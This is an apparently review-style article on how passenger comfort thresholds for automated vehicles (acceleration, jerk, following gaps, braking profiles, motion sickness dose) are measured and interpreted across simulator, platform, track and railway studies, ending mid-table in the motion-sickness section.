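# Passenger comfort thresholds for automated driving: how they are measured and whose should count

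## What a comfort threshold is and how passengers are asked for one

An automated vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates without a human driver for all or part of a trip, and during that time everyone inside is a passenger. Its software has to include numbers that a human driver never needs to state, such as how hard to brake for a red light, how fast to take a bend and how closely to follow the car in front. Within the safe range, much depends on what passengers find comfortable, which varies from person to person.

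In *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023) interpret 1.23 m/s², a figure from a simulator experiment, as a possible limit of acceptable acceleration. A vehicle braking steadily at that rate from 50 km/h needs about 11 s and 78 m to stop. At 3 m/s², it needs about 4.6 s and 32 m.

Acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, in metres per second squared (m/s²). Longitudinal acceleration acts along the direction of travel and includes braking as well as speeding up, while lateral acceleration acts sideways, in bends and lane changes. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, in m/s³. A vehicle that takes one second to build up to 3 m/s² of braking has a jerk of 3 m/s³. If it takes a quarter of a second, the jerk is 12 m/s³, although the braking that follows is the same. The "steady" braking described above leaves out this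 build-up. Easing the brakes on over one second would add about half a second and 7 m to either stop.

A vehicle making the gentle stop has to start braking 46 m earlier, so it needs information about the red light sooner. It also reaches the line about 3.3 s later than a vehicle that holds its speed and then brakes at 3 m/s².

Following another car involves a similar trade-off, because a longer gap takes up more road. The usual measure is the time gap, which is the distance from the front of a vehicle to the rear of the one ahead, divided by the follower's speed. At 50 km/h, 20 m of clear road is a time gap of 1.4 s. Time headway is the time between the fronts of two successive vehicles passing the same point, so it also includes the length of the leading vehicle. If the car in front is 4.5 m long, the same 20 m gives a headway of nearly 1.8 s. Many researchers write "headway" when they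 mean the gap.

### Four things that go by the name of comfort

Acute bodily discomfort is the brief discomfort passengers feel when a vehicle's motion pushes their bodies, making the head nod and the belt tighten. De Winkel and colleagues focus on this kind of discomfort, treating braking, accelerating, cornering and changing lanes as separate short pulses. They distinguish it from motion sickness, which low-frequency movement causes over a longer time, and from the high-frequency vibration that suspension and seat designers have long tried to reduce.

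A passenger can feel unsafe without feeling any force from the car's motion, for example when the car glides smoothly towards the back of a truck. Liking a driving style is a separate judgement about the whole pattern of speeds, accelerations, gaps and lane positions. Someone may find a cautious style gentle and safe but still want a faster one when late for an appointment.

Two experiments that both report "discomfort" measured very different things. In *Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving*, Beggiato, Hollander and colleagues (2026) put 28 people in a simulator that did not move. The participants felt no acceleration, so any discomfort came from what they saw or expected. In the city drives, they reported the most discomfort at roadworks on an urban highway, followed by approaches to red traffic lights. De Winkel and colleagues instead had 23 participants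 sit on a moving platform with their eyes closed. These participants had no traffic to worry about, though some disliked not knowing when the next push would come. A vehicle could do well on either test and badly on the other.

Other researchers deliberately combine different senses of comfort. *Motion Comfort Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes rides through San Francisco with two participants, in which discomfort included both unwanted body movement, as in a sharp brake, and perceived outside risk, such as a car too close ahead. Hajiseyedjavadi and colleagues went further and asked people a yes-or-no question about whether the driving was "safe/natural/comfortable". Peng (2024), in *Understanding and Improving User Comfort in Automated Driving*, objects that answers to such a question may reflect safety more than the other two qualities, since safety is probably the easiest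 to judge.

This confusion comes from passengers as well as researchers. In *How do older passengers of automated vehicles experience comfort on road?*, Peng, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) asked passengers how comfort, trust and feeling safe were related, and found that people had trouble telling them apart. One man said that trusting the car and feeling safe in it were the same thing for him.

Researchers also disagree about whether comfort is more than a lack of discomfort. Some define it as only that, but Zhang and colleagues concluded in 1996, from research on chairs, that discomfort comes from pain, soreness and stiffness, while comfort comes from relaxation and well-being. If that holds in cars, removing every harsh movement would leave a passenger neutral rather than comfortable. Peng, Horn and colleagues (2024) came to a similar view in *Conceptualising user comfort in automated driving*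 after a workshop with nine experts, who wanted, for instance, good communication from the vehicle and behaviour that matched riders' expectations.

The interviews also suggest that comfort and discomfort can coexist. Nine of the 27 passengers described both, typically a bumpy ride over speed bumps on a trip they called comfortable overall. The discomforts were mild, so we can't tell from the interviews whether the same would be true of a very rough ride.

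Not everyone separates comfort from discomfort. Devriendt, Sarrazin and colleagues (2025), in *A Multimodal Sensor Setup for In Situ Comparison of Driving Dynamics*, treated them as the two ends of one scale and gave passengers a dial that ran from one to the other. A single scale is convenient for measurement, but a passenger who is both jolted and content has no obvious place to set the dial. The practical consequence for thresholds is fairly modest. Most thresholds mark where complaints begin, so a vehicle that stays below them all may still give a ride that nobody enjoys.

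### A threshold is a point on a curve

A comfort threshold is the value of a motion quantity, such as braking strength, beyond which a stated share of passengers, or one passenger on a stated share of occasions, reports discomfort. Almost nobody complains about very gentle braking, nearly everyone complains about an emergency stop, and the share climbs in between, so a threshold has no definite meaning unless the share is given. For sideways acceleration on Swedish trains, de Winkel and colleagues cite a threshold of 0.84 m/s² at which 20% of reports were of discomfort, and one of 1.18 m/s² at 50%. Both are correct thresholds for the same kind of ride, but an operator who adopts the higher one accepts many more complaints.

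The wording of the question matters just as much. De Winkel and colleagues worked out where their participants' answers passed from one verbal label to the next. For short forward pushes, "Good" ended at 0.89 m/s², "So-so" at 1.23 and "Bad" at 1.89 (the values for backward pushes, as in braking, were 0.10 lower). At those three forward values, the stop from 50 km/h would take about 108, 78 and 51 m, so the braking distance depends on which label sets the threshold, even with the same participants and pushes.

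Comfort thresholds can also depend on the situation. According to ISO 2631, an international standard on how vibration affects the body, a vibration that people find unacceptable in one setting may be pleasant or even exhilarating in another. The same seems to be true of braking. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment by Carlowitz and colleagues in which passengers preferred gentle deceleration but accepted harder braking once they understood that the vehicle was giving way to a pedestrian who had appeared unexpectedly.

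Comfort limits are often quoted without stating what share of people they apply to, what question those people answered, or what kind of traffic they were in. *Influence of Pedestrian Collision Warning Systems on Driver Behavior* (2021), for example, uses limits from earlier work under which jerk within ±1 m/s³ is comfortable, up to ±2 m/s³ is acceptable, and anything beyond that is unsafe. The label "unsafe" also describes danger rather than comfort.

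A comfort threshold can become a limit for the vehicle's software. A personal limit comes from one passenger's responses and applies to that passenger. A population limit applies to everyone and is set at a level that a chosen share of passengers finds acceptable. A regulatory limit is set by a binding vehicle regulation, whether or not comfort was the reason for it.

### Ways of asking

Elicitation means any procedure for getting a threshold or a preference from a passenger. The simplest is a rating scale, on which the passenger marks a number after a manoeuvre or a whole ride. The researcher then averages the marks and decides which average counts as too uncomfortable.

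Peng lists scales with 5, 11 and 100 points, and the top mark means "very uncomfortable" on one and "completely comfortable" on another. It is unclear whether a 3 out of 5 in one experiment matches a 50 out of 100 in the next. A single question also leaves each passenger free to choose which of the four kinds of comfort to rate. Longer questionnaires, such as the 32-item one Hartwich and colleagues used, reduce that problem, but passengers can't fill them in while the car is braking. They answer from memory instead, and one bad moment may affect how they rate a long, otherwise quiet ride. Peng, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Passengers’ Comfort and Perceived Safety in Automated Driving*, write that the field still lacks a commonly accepted and validated scale.

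Magnitude estimation avoids a fixed scale. The passenger feels a reference motion, gives it a number, and then gives every later motion a number in proportion. De Winkel and colleagues used it as follows:

1. In three training trials, participants felt a pulse with average characteristics and learned to call it 100.
2. They then felt 136 pulses in random order and said a number after each. A pulse twice as uncomfortable was 200, one half as uncomfortable 50.
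3. Afterwards they wrote down which number on their own scale matched each of seven labels, from "Excellent" to "Terrible".
4. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's labels, *number = a × n^b*, where *n* is the position of the label from 1 to 7, and used it to convert all the answers to a common scale.

The median value of *b* was 1.33. With that exponent, "Terrible" gets a number about 13 times as large as "Excellent", and the steps between labels widen towards the bad end. The procedure handles differences in how large or small people's numbers are well. It is more vulnerable to the choice of motions, because a pulse that seems harsh in a gentle series might seem ordinary in a rough one. Participants could also give a number to a label they had never needed to use. The estimated border of "Terrible" for forward pushes, 2.12 m/s², is an extrapolation, because the pulses peaked at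 2 m/s².

Neither method shows when during a ride the discomfort began. To record that, researchers give the passenger a lever or button. In the simulator drives of Beggiato and colleagues, participants squeezed a spring-loaded trigger harder the more uncomfortable they felt, and the software recorded its position 60 times a second on a scale from 0 to 100. The resulting trace shows when discomfort began, peaked and ended. The trace also responded to risk, as it should. On average, it rose earlier and higher when the vehicle began braking 6 m behind a slower truck than it had a year earlier, when braking began at 12.5 m (a time gap of 0.45 s at 100 km/h).

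When a passenger doesn't press the lever, the reason is unclear. Seven of the 28 participants never pressed it in the first city drive, and four of those seven didn't press it in the second either. They may have been entirely at ease, or they may have thought nothing was worth pressing it for. Handset use varied so much that Beggiato and colleagues compared people's ranks instead of their raw values. They found rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.82 between drives a year apart, which they take as a sign that discomfort is a fairly stable trait. That is plausible, but a stable habit of pressing hard or hardly at all would produce the same correlations, so the handset data alone can't distinguish the two.

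*Development and Evaluation of Comfort Assessment Approaches for Passengers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) compares continuous pressing with separate smartphone ratings in a driving simulator, and the smartphone ratings generally performed better. Buttons with only two answers are even easier for passengers. Peng, Hajiseyedjavadi and Merat (2022) include one such method in their comparison of real-time techniques, *A comparison of two methodologies for subjective evaluation of comfort*. Yes-or-no answers directly give the share of passengers who are comfortable, which a threshold needs, but they don't distinguish mild dislike from alarm. Some researchers record heart rate or skin conductance instead, though they still need passengers' own reports to interpret the signals.

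A researcher can also have passengers experience two rides and choose the better one, instead of rating them on a scale, and then record the share who prefer each. With many pairs, a statistical model can use those shares to rank the rides and estimate how far apart they are in preference. People find choosing easy, and differences in how they use numbers don't affect the results. But passengers may find even the preferred ride unpleasant, so their choices can't establish a threshold unless they can also choose something like "neither is acceptable". The order of the rides also matters, because the second is fresher in memory and less novel. Devriendt and colleagues, who used ratings, faced the same problem with laps driven in defensive, normal and aggressive styles. They randomised the order, then had passengers ride all three again in a different order.

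In principle, the most direct method is to let the passenger adjust the setting. The passenger turns braking strength or following distance up and down until it feels right, which gives a result in m/s² or seconds. People tend to stop near the control's starting position, so a careful experimenter starts some trials too harsh and others too gentle. Having control also changes what the passenger feels. Someone who has just chosen firmer braking expects it, and participants in de Winkel and colleagues' study complained specifically about pushes they could not predict. A setting found this way may therefore be harsher than the same person would accept when the car controls the setting.

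Interviews can show which aspects of driving a comfort threshold should cover, but they don't give its value. Peng and colleagues drove people aged over 60 around Delft in a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden human drives while the passenger believes the vehicle is automated. They then interviewed each passenger for about half an hour and sorted the answers into themes. Of the 27 people whose interviews they analysed, 16 mentioned the distance to other road users and 10 mentioned acceleration or braking.

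Those counts show what came to mind, not what mattered most. The interviewers asked about safety, trust and familiarity because these were part of their own theory of comfort, and those questions influenced the answers. The hidden drivers had also been told to brake gently and keep large distances, so the passengers had little harsh driving to complain about. Peng and colleagues say they were not trying to quantify what counts as a "sufficient" distance.

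## Experiments on acceleration and jerk

Many of the acceleration figures that engineers use for automated cars come from older research on trams and trains. Passengers there often stand, and researchers wanted to know how quickly a vehicle could pull away or brake before people lost their balance. Passengers belted into car seats don't face the same problem, so it matters where each figure came from.

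### Losing balance on a streetcar

In the early 1930s, C. F. Hirshfeld tested how much acceleration standing passengers could take, as part of the design work for a standard American streetcar. *A Survey of Longitudinal Acceleration Comfort Studies in Ground Transportation Vehicles* (Hoberock, 1976) describes the experiment. The 110 participants, aged 11 to 78, stood in a small car on a smooth track, and the apparatus recorded when they moved a foot or grabbed a handrail.

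People who faced forward with nothing to hold lost their balance at 1.6 m/s² on average. Holding an overhead strap raised the figure to 2.3 m/s², and holding a vertical pole raised it to 2.7 m/s². The lowest figure for any direction was 1.3 m/s², but the sources differ on which direction that was. Hoberock's table gives it for people facing backward, while *Passenger Stability Within Moving Railway Vehicles* (Powell and Palacín, 2015) gives it for people facing forward, who tip onto their heels when the vehicle accelerates. Later braking tests in Japan fit Powell and Palacín's version better, because the standing passengers who felt the braking most strongly were also the ones it tipped onto their heels.

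Hirshfeld also varied how quickly the acceleration built up. At 1.5 m/s², people kept their balance in 42% of tests at the lowest of three jerk values, but in 70% at the highest, about 2 m/s³. He suggested that a brisk start made people brace at once, whereas a slow start let them stand loosely until the acceleration was already strong. But when the car started with a jerk of 3 m/s³ or more, nobody stayed balanced even at 1.07 m/s², a level most people had managed in the slower starts.

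Reaction times may explain the collapse. According to Powell and Palacín, leg muscles need about 0.12 s to start resisting a push, while larger movements such as bending at the hips take around 1 s. At 3 m/s³ the car reaches 1.07 m/s² in about 0.35 s, too soon for the larger movements to help. The improvement at moderate jerk is less certain. Hirshfeld tested different people in different conditions and pooled their results, so differences between the people may account for some of it.

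### Eleven studies and a cautious range

Hoberock found eleven studies of comfort during acceleration and braking, including Hirshfeld's. Researchers asked passengers for their opinions in six of them and measured something else, such as lost balance or how hard drivers braked, in the other five. For public transport, he concluded that steady, non-emergency accelerations of 0.11 to 0.15 g (1.08 to 1.47 m/s²) were acceptable in most studies, and that higher values might be too. He thought passengers were unlikely to accept jerk above 0.30 g/s (2.94 m/s³) on most public transport. Otherwise, he saw no satisfactory basis for preferring one pattern of acceleration and jerk to another.

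In 1940, eight managers from the General Motors test site rated stops from 70 mph and described an average deceleration of 2.6 m/s² as comfortable for passengers. Twelve members of a British Railways committee later rode in an electric train and described a deceleration of about 1.25 m/s² as "strong and slightly uncomfortable". The train's seats ran along its sides, so braking pushed the committee members sideways, which probably explains part of the difference between the two results.

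Ratings also varied with the raters' occupation. In 1972 tests of small automated transit vehicles, men who worked in transport gave milder ratings than men who did not in nine comparisons out of ten. Engineers and managers had supplied all the ratings in several of the earlier studies, so those results may overstate what passengers will tolerate.

Even within a single group, a designer could defend very different jerk limits, depending on whom the limit was meant to satisfy. Japanese researchers collected 7,000 ratings from about 40 students, who kept their eyes closed while a train braked from 70 km/h. For seated students facing forward, the average rating reached the upper end of "remarkable", the researchers' limit for normal braking, at a jerk of about 12 m/s³. Ratings one standard deviation more severe than average reached the same point at about 3 m/s³, a quarter of that jerk.

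Hoberock also doubted that questionnaires could establish what passengers will accept. Someone who marks a ride as unacceptable may still take it every morning because it is fast, and nobody had compared ratings with ridership on a large scale. Nor had anyone checked whether the results could be repeated, or whether a stop feels worse after twenty others on the same trip.

### How the range hardened

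Later authors have reported Hoberock's numbers more accurately than his doubts about them. Powell and Palacín present 0.11 to 0.15 g as a suggested range for "maximum permissible accelerations", although Hoberock had written that acceptable values could be larger. They judge the range reasonable, partly because British trains and trams operate near it, but also say that people vary too much for precise limits. De Winkel and colleagues describe 1.47 m/s² as Hoberock's expected upper limit and say it agrees with their own figure of 1.23 m/s². The agreement is weak support for either number, since Hoberock's range came from a mix of standing, seated and sideways-facing passengers.

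Jerk limits have similarly come to be treated as established. *Development of a Connected and Automated Vehicle Longitudinal Control Model* (2020) adopts the ±1 and ±2 m/s³ limits mentioned earlier. It then concludes from a simulated column of four cars, without testing any passengers, that passengers would be comfortable. *Energy Consumption Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles via Positive Control Input Minimization* (2025) compares its braking-jerk limit of −2.5 m/s³ with experiments that suggest a smaller magnitude, and repeats its simulations with stricter limits. The stricter limits made braking smoother but reduced the energy advantage of the paper's method because they left the car fewer ways to drive.

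In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) trained driving software in simulated traffic and built comfort limits into its controls. Every tenth of a second, a program worked out which combinations of acceleration and steering would keep the car within the limits, and the software could choose only from those. The limits came from earlier work with three profiles. The researchers used two of them, a "normal" profile based on seated passengers and an "aggressive" one based on the extremes of human driving. They showed the third and tightest profile, which came from public transport data on freestanding passengers losing their posture, only for reference.

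| Limits in the simulation | Vehicles reaching their goal | Vehicles colliding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Aggressive profile | 96.9% | 1.65% |
| Normal profile | 92.7% | 2.27% |

Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue that the figures without limits look better than they should, because the software avoided collisions with violent last-second manoeuvres that no passenger would accept. Passengers may well reject such manoeuvres in routine driving, but most would surely prefer one to a crash. Unrealistic driving also can't explain why collisions rise from the aggressive profile to the normal one, since both stay within what human drivers do. A comfort limit in a real car therefore needs an exception for emergencies.

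### Swedish trains and the trouble with measuring jerk

Research on Swedish railways produced some of the few thresholds reported with the share of passengers they apply to. According to de Winkel and colleagues, Andersson and Nilstam (1984) found that people walking through a train tolerated the least acceleration and jerk, people standing tolerated more, and people sitting tolerated the most. Förstberg (2000) built on their work and studied individual sideways movements.

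The thresholds mentioned earlier, 0.84 m/s² for 20% discomfort and 1.18 m/s² for 50%, come from this research, but their exact origin is unclear. De Winkel and colleagues credit both to Förstberg in their introduction, but in their discussion they credit the 0.84 m/s² threshold to Andersson and Nilstam.

The matching jerk thresholds were 0.42 and 0.6 m/s³, about a seventh and a fifth of the 2.94 m/s³ that Hoberock doubted passengers would accept. Greater sensitivity among the Swedish passengers probably doesn't explain so large a gap. Dividing each acceleration threshold by its jerk threshold gives about 2 s in both cases, which suggests that stronger sideways movements on these trains also had proportionally more jerk. If so, passengers may have been objecting to the acceleration, and the jerk thresholds may only reflect the jerk that accompanied it.

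Filtering makes the comparison harder still. Researchers usually calculate jerk from the change between successive accelerometer readings, which amplifies noise, so they smooth the signal. This also removes some real jerk. For example, if a car's acceleration rises by 2 m/s² in 0.2 s, the jerk is 10 m/s³. If a researcher first averages the acceleration over a 1 s moving window, the calculated jerk never exceeds 2 m/s³, although the passenger felt the same push.

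Förstberg tried two combinations of filters. With one, the acceleration and jerk thresholds were 0.84 m/s² and 0.42 m/s³, and with the other they were 0.52 m/s² and 1.18 m/s³. The second jerk threshold is nearly three times the first, though De Winkel and colleagues call the difference slight. A jerk limit is therefore hard to use unless its filter is specified, because a car could meet or exceed it depending on how the engineer processed the signal.

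### Measuring discomfort one push at a time

De Winkel and colleagues suspected that smoothing had hidden uncomfortable jerks in earlier data, so they tested jerks of up to 15 m/s³. They also separated acceleration from jerk as far as their equipment allowed. The participants were university staff and students with an average age of 29. They sat with their eyes closed in the front half of a Toyota Yaris on the moving platform, wearing a seat belt and a neck collar.

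In each push, the seat accelerated in one direction, then equally hard in the other, and came to rest a short distance away. The acceleration followed one full cycle of either a sine wave or a triangular wave. The researchers chose six peak accelerations from 0.4 to 2 m/s² and six peak jerks from 0.5 to 15 m/s³, but the platform couldn't produce every combination. That left 15 sine pulses and 19 triangular ones, each in four directions, which makes the 136 pushes described earlier.

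For sine pulses, the table lists the peak accelerations that separate each verbal label from the next, including the researchers' adjustments for direction.

| Label | Forward (m/s²) | Backward, as in braking (m/s²) | Sideways (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | up to 0.28 | up to 0.18 | up to 0.03 |
| Very good | up to 0.56 | up to 0.46 | up to 0.31 |
| Good | up to 0.89 | up to 0.79 | up to 0.64 |
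| So-so | up to 1.23 | up to 1.13 | up to 0.98 |
| Bad | up to 1.89 | up to 1.79 | up to 1.64 |
| Very bad | up to 2.12 | up to 2.02 | up to 1.87 |
| Terrible | above 2.12 | above 2.02 | above 1.87 |

For triangular pulses, every value is 0.26 m/s² higher. The adjustments are averages and look doubtful for weak pushes, since they imply that a sideways push must stay below 0.03 m/s² to feel excellent. In a separate analysis, de Winkel and colleagues found that the difference between forward and sideways pushes grew with acceleration, so a constant adjustment probably overstates the difference for weak pushes and understates it for strong ones.

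The borders also depend on a statistical choice. De Winkel and colleagues placed each border where the log-odds of that label or a better one were 0.5, a probability of about 62%. So at 1.23 m/s², their model predicts that about 38% of a typical participant's answers would be "Bad" or worse.

Treating the top of "So-so" as the limit of acceptable acceleration is also a choice. Wertheim and Hogema (1997), in *Thresholds, comfort and maximum acceptability of horizontal accelerations associated with car driving*, distinguish three levels of acceleration: the lowest people can perceive, the highest they find comfortable and the highest they will accept. The Japanese train tests support the distinction, since passengers who felt braking strongly did not always call it unacceptable. "So-so" sounds closer to the limit of comfort than to the limit of acceptance, so people may well accept more than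 1.23 m/s² when they have a reason to.

### Why more jerk felt better

Higher acceleration made pushes more uncomfortable for 22 of the 23 participants. In the model for the whole group, an extra 1 m/s² worsened the rating by about 2.3 labels. Raising jerk from 1 to 15 m/s³ improved the rating, but only by about 0.7 of a label.

That seems backwards, because a sudden push ought to feel like a kick. The explanation probably lies in the pulses. In a sine pulse, the peak jerk *J*, the peak acceleration *A* and the frequency *f* are tied together:

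*J* = 2π*fA*, so the pulse lasts *T* = 1/*f* = 2π*A*/*J*.

If the peak acceleration stays the same, a pulse with more jerk has to be shorter. At 1.1 m/s², raising the jerk from 4 to 15 m/s³ shortens the pulse from about 1.7 s to 0.46 s. It also reduces the distance the seat travels, *AT*²/2π, from 52 cm to less than 4 cm. A participant comparing two such pulses might reasonably prefer the one with more jerk because it is shorter and moves them less.

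The platform could move only 51 cm from its centre, slightly too little for even the longer pulse in that example. The experiment therefore lacked strong, slow pushes like those of ordinary braking. Participants did experience large differences in duration at the lowest acceleration, 0.4 m/s², where a sine pulse lasted 2.5 s with a jerk of 1 m/s³ and 0.17 s with a jerk of 15 m/s³.

Duration may also help explain why people preferred triangular pulses. A triangular pulse lasts 4*A*/*J*, which makes it about 36% shorter than a sine pulse with the same peak acceleration and jerk. De Winkel and colleagues point out that the triangular pulse's jerk stays constant for long stretches, which could itself be pleasant, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the shorter duration.

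Participants also differed in ways the average doesn't show. In the individual models, more jerk reduced discomfort for 12 people, increased it for 6 and made no detectable difference for 5. Height, weight, age and sex didn't explain these differences. In conversation afterwards, some participants said the sharpest pushes were over too quickly to matter, while others said a stronger kick was worse. A single jerk limit would therefore suit some people better than others.

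These results don't justify abrupt braking in an automated car. A car stopping from 50 km/h has to lose the same amount of speed however the braking begins. If it brakes at a steady 1.23 m/s², building up to that deceleration with a jerk of 8 m/s³ instead of 1 m/s³ shortens the stop only from about 11.9 to 11.4 s. The passenger feels a sharper jolt but gets almost none of the relief that a shorter pulse gave people on the platform. The neck collar may also have softened the jolt in the experiment by limiting the head nodding that makes a jerky stop unpleasant. De Winkel and colleagues didn't test the sudden jumps in acceleration that occur in abrupt braking, and they acknowledge that higher jerk may still increase discomfort.

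Engineers still seem to be cautious about high jerk. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) repeats the explanation that high jerk tends to be brief, but its training method penalises both high jerk and strong acceleration, which is sensible for a car approaching traffic lights.

### The vibration standard and short pushes

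The vibration method in ISO 2631, the international vibration standard, turns a recorded movement into a comfort score. It filters the acceleration so that some frequencies count more than others, then takes the root mean square, a kind of average over time. De Winkel and colleagues tested whether this score could predict their participants' ratings. They measured the fit with adjusted R², which is close to 1 when predictions match the ratings and close to 0 when they are useless.

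| Method | Median adjusted R² across participants |
|---|---|
| ISO 2631 vibration method | 0.24 |
| ISO 2631 shock method | 0.61 |
| Model of how the inner ear and brain register motion | 0.64 |
| Statistical model based on this experiment | 0.75 |

The vibration method predicted discomfort poorly for most participants and hardly at all for some, with a quarter at 0.01 or below. Its filter predicted more discomfort as frequency rose over the tested range, but participants reported less. The method also averages over time, which suits a single push poorly because people reacted mainly to the peak.

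The standard's shock method serves a different purpose, estimating harm to the spine. It predicts how the spine responds to a movement, raises each peak of that response to the sixth power, adds the results and takes the sixth root, so the score depends mostly on the largest peak. Adding a second, equal peak raises the score by only 12%, whereas doubling the height of a single peak doubles it. The method's scores therefore had a correlation of 0.93 with peak acceleration, which is probably why the method worked. The inner-ear model also followed peak acceleration closely.

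The shock method also has a practical problem. De Winkel and colleagues found that a formula in the standard gave a different filter value from the standard's example program, and they couldn't find out why. Both versions predicted the ratings about equally well, but with the formula's value the output was more than ten times as large as the input, so two engineers following the standard could get very different scores for the same stop.

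The statistical model has an advantage because the researchers chose its variables using the same ratings they then tested it on. It also needs a new experiment for every new shape of push, so engineers can't apply it directly to a recorded drive. The vibration method may still suit the steady shaking it was designed for. For braking and lane changes, peak acceleration is simpler and seems to predict discomfort better.

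### Braking with eyes open

Horn, Rossner and colleagues (2024), in *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving*, tested braking in a real automated car, where participants could see why the car was about to slow, unlike on the moving platform. The 36 participants, aged 19 to 63, each sat in the driver's seat of a Volkswagen Golf on a closed track in Germany, with a safety driver beside them. On every lap the car slowed for two bends and a speed-limit sign, then halted at a stop sign. Participants rated each manoeuvre from 1 (uncomfortable) to 7 (comfortable).

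The researchers compared three ways of braking. They based two on the technique of a professional chauffeur, who released the accelerator and let the car coast for about 2 s before pressing the brake.

| Profile | How the braking builds up | Peak deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| One-Step | jerk of 0.6 m/s³ up to the peak | 1.0 m/s² |
| Two-Step V1 | 1.0 m/s³ up to 0.5 m/s², a 2 s pause, then 0.3 m/s³ | 1.0 m/s² |
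| Two-Step V2 | 1.0 m/s³ up to 0.5 m/s², a 2 s pause, then 0.6 m/s³ | 1.5 m/s² |

People liked all three profiles, rating each above 6 on average in every situation. The differences between profiles were not statistically significant (p = 0.053), but small differences would have been hard to detect because so many ratings were near the top of the scale. Eleven participants said they couldn't tell at least two of the profiles apart while playing a game on a phone.

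The high ratings for Two-Step V2 are hard to reconcile with the platform experiment, in which a backward push of 1.5 m/s² falls in the middle of "Bad". One likely reason is the lower jerk, which never exceeded 1 m/s³ in the car, whereas de Winkel and colleagues calculated their category borders for 8 m/s³. If that is the reason, low jerk does help in a real stop, contrary to the average result on the platform.

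Knowing what was coming may also have mattered. Participants rode the same loop repeatedly, and the dashboard announced upcoming manoeuvres. Watching the road at the moment of braking seems to have mattered less. During the phone game, participants looked at the road 7% of the time, down from 72%, but their comfort ratings did not change significantly. The game also took their minds off the movement, however, so this result is not a clean test of expectation. Half of the 34 participants in the analysis said they noticed the car's motion only faintly while playing.

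Participants ranked Two-Step V1 first more often than Two-Step V2, though not significantly more often than One-Step. Horn and colleagues connect the preference for V1 with its lower jerk, but V1's jerk was lower only in its later stage. It began with the same jerk as V2 and a higher jerk than One-Step. V1 also had a lower peak deceleration than V2, so the ranking can't show whether people disliked the jerk or the stronger braking.

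Passengers don't always prefer gentler braking. Participants rated the complete stop higher than the other manoeuvres, and some said they wanted a quick, responsive stop so they could get moving again. Horn and colleagues also describe an earlier test-track experiment by Scherer and colleagues (2016), in which people preferred constant braking with a peak of 1.35 m/s² to a profile copied from human drivers with a peak of 0.81 m/s². They felt the gentler profile started braking too early. A passenger who can see an empty road and a distant stop sign may find very early braking irritating, even if it feels gentle.

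Su and Jia (2025), in *Study and Analysis of Human Discomfort in Autonomous Vehicles*, also let people watch the road, but in a moving simulator. Their 20 participants took 27 trips in gentle, normal and aggressive styles and pressed a button harder when they felt more uncomfortable. The trips were closer to a real ride than a series of isolated pushes, but the study doesn't repeat the platform experiment with eyes open, because the styles differed in speed, overtaking and following distance all at once. The gentle style also included quicker sideways manoeuvres than the normal one.

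Su and Jia also rescaled each person's button presses to that person's own average and spread. This removes differences in how hard people press, but also each person's overall level of discomfort. Someone slightly uneasy throughout and someone miserable throughout could produce the same scores. The results can show which moments were worse than others but can't provide a threshold in m/s².

*Experimental Setup for the Comfort Evaluation in Automated Vehicle* (Guo, Kedia and colleagues, 2026) is a test plan for braking comfort published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It varies the car's initial speed and the distance available for stopping, and records acceleration, jerk and braking time. Speed and distance are sensible starting points because together they determine how gentle a stop can be. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h with 40 m to stop must decelerate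 at an average of at least 2.4 m/s². Repeatable measurements of this kind would let engineers compare two cars fairly, but deciding whether either car is comfortable also requires ratings from passengers.

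## Experiments on motion sickness

The experiments described so far asked people about single pushes and single stops, but motion sickness builds up over minutes, mostly from slow, repeated changes of speed and direction. A passenger can therefore become ill even when every movement is gentle. Karjanto, Wils and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Perception of Comfort in Acceleration Variation*, put the frequencies that cause sickness at 0.1 to 0.5 Hz, or one full back-and-forth cycle every 2 to 10 s. Stop-and-go traffic and winding roads produce this kind of motion.

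If a car's speed drifts about 2.4 km/h above and below its average once every 6 s, the usual formula for motion sickness predicts that about 7% of adults would vomit within half an hour. The car's acceleration would peak at about 0.7 m/s² and its jerk at less than 0.8 m/s³. Each push would still count as "Good" on the scale that de Winkel and colleagues developed using a moving platform, and the car would stay within the strictest of the jerk limits that engineers have borrowed for cars.

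### A dose instead of a peak

The formula comes from ISO 2631-1, the part of the international vibration standard that covers motion sickness. It adds up motion over the whole trip to give a motion sickness dose value:

MSDV = ( ∫₀ᵀ *a*<sub>w</sub>(*t*)² d*t* )^½

Here *T* is the length of the trip in seconds and *a*<sub>w</sub> is the acceleration after filtering. The filter leaves motion near 0.17 Hz almost unchanged and weakens much slower or faster motion. The dose has the unit m/s^1.5, and one third of it is the predicted percentage of people who vomit in a mixed group of men and women.

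The drifting car has a root-mean-square filtered acceleration of about 0.5 m/s². Over half an hour (1,800 s), the dose is 0.5 × √1,800, or about 21 m/s^1.5. Dividing that by three gives the 7%.

Halving the acceleration halves the dose, but halving the length of the trip only reduces it to 71% of its original value. A passenger could therefore ride four times as long at half the acceleration and receive the same dose. Smoother driving matters more on a long trip than comparing single manoeuvres would suggest.

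### From ships to cars

*Beyond Seasickness* (Bos, Diels and Souman, 2022) traces the standard to the Second World War, when seasickness left soldiers unfit to fight after sea crossings. The laboratory experiments and sea trials that followed concentrated on vertical motion, the main cause of sickness on large ships. A car's vertical motion is mostly above 1 Hz, which the standard treats as almost harmless. Braking, accelerating and cornering produce more motion at the lower frequencies that cause sickness, but that motion is horizontal.

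The factor of one third therefore has no established meaning for a car, and the 7% for the drifting car is a worked example, not a forecast. The formula also predicts only vomiting. Car passengers usually get headaches, cold sweats or dizziness well before they vomit, and a driver can slow down or stop when they complain.

Karjanto and colleagues' experiment shows that the vertical dose can be misleading. Fourteen students played a game on a tablet during two Wizard of Oz rides of about ten minutes around a Dutch campus. The hidden driver aimed to brake at 0.33 to 0.76 g (3.2 to 7.5 m/s²) in the assertive ride and at 0.14 to 0.33 g in the defensive ride. Participants rated their discomfort every minute from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme).

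| | Defensive ride | Assertive ride |
|---|---|---|
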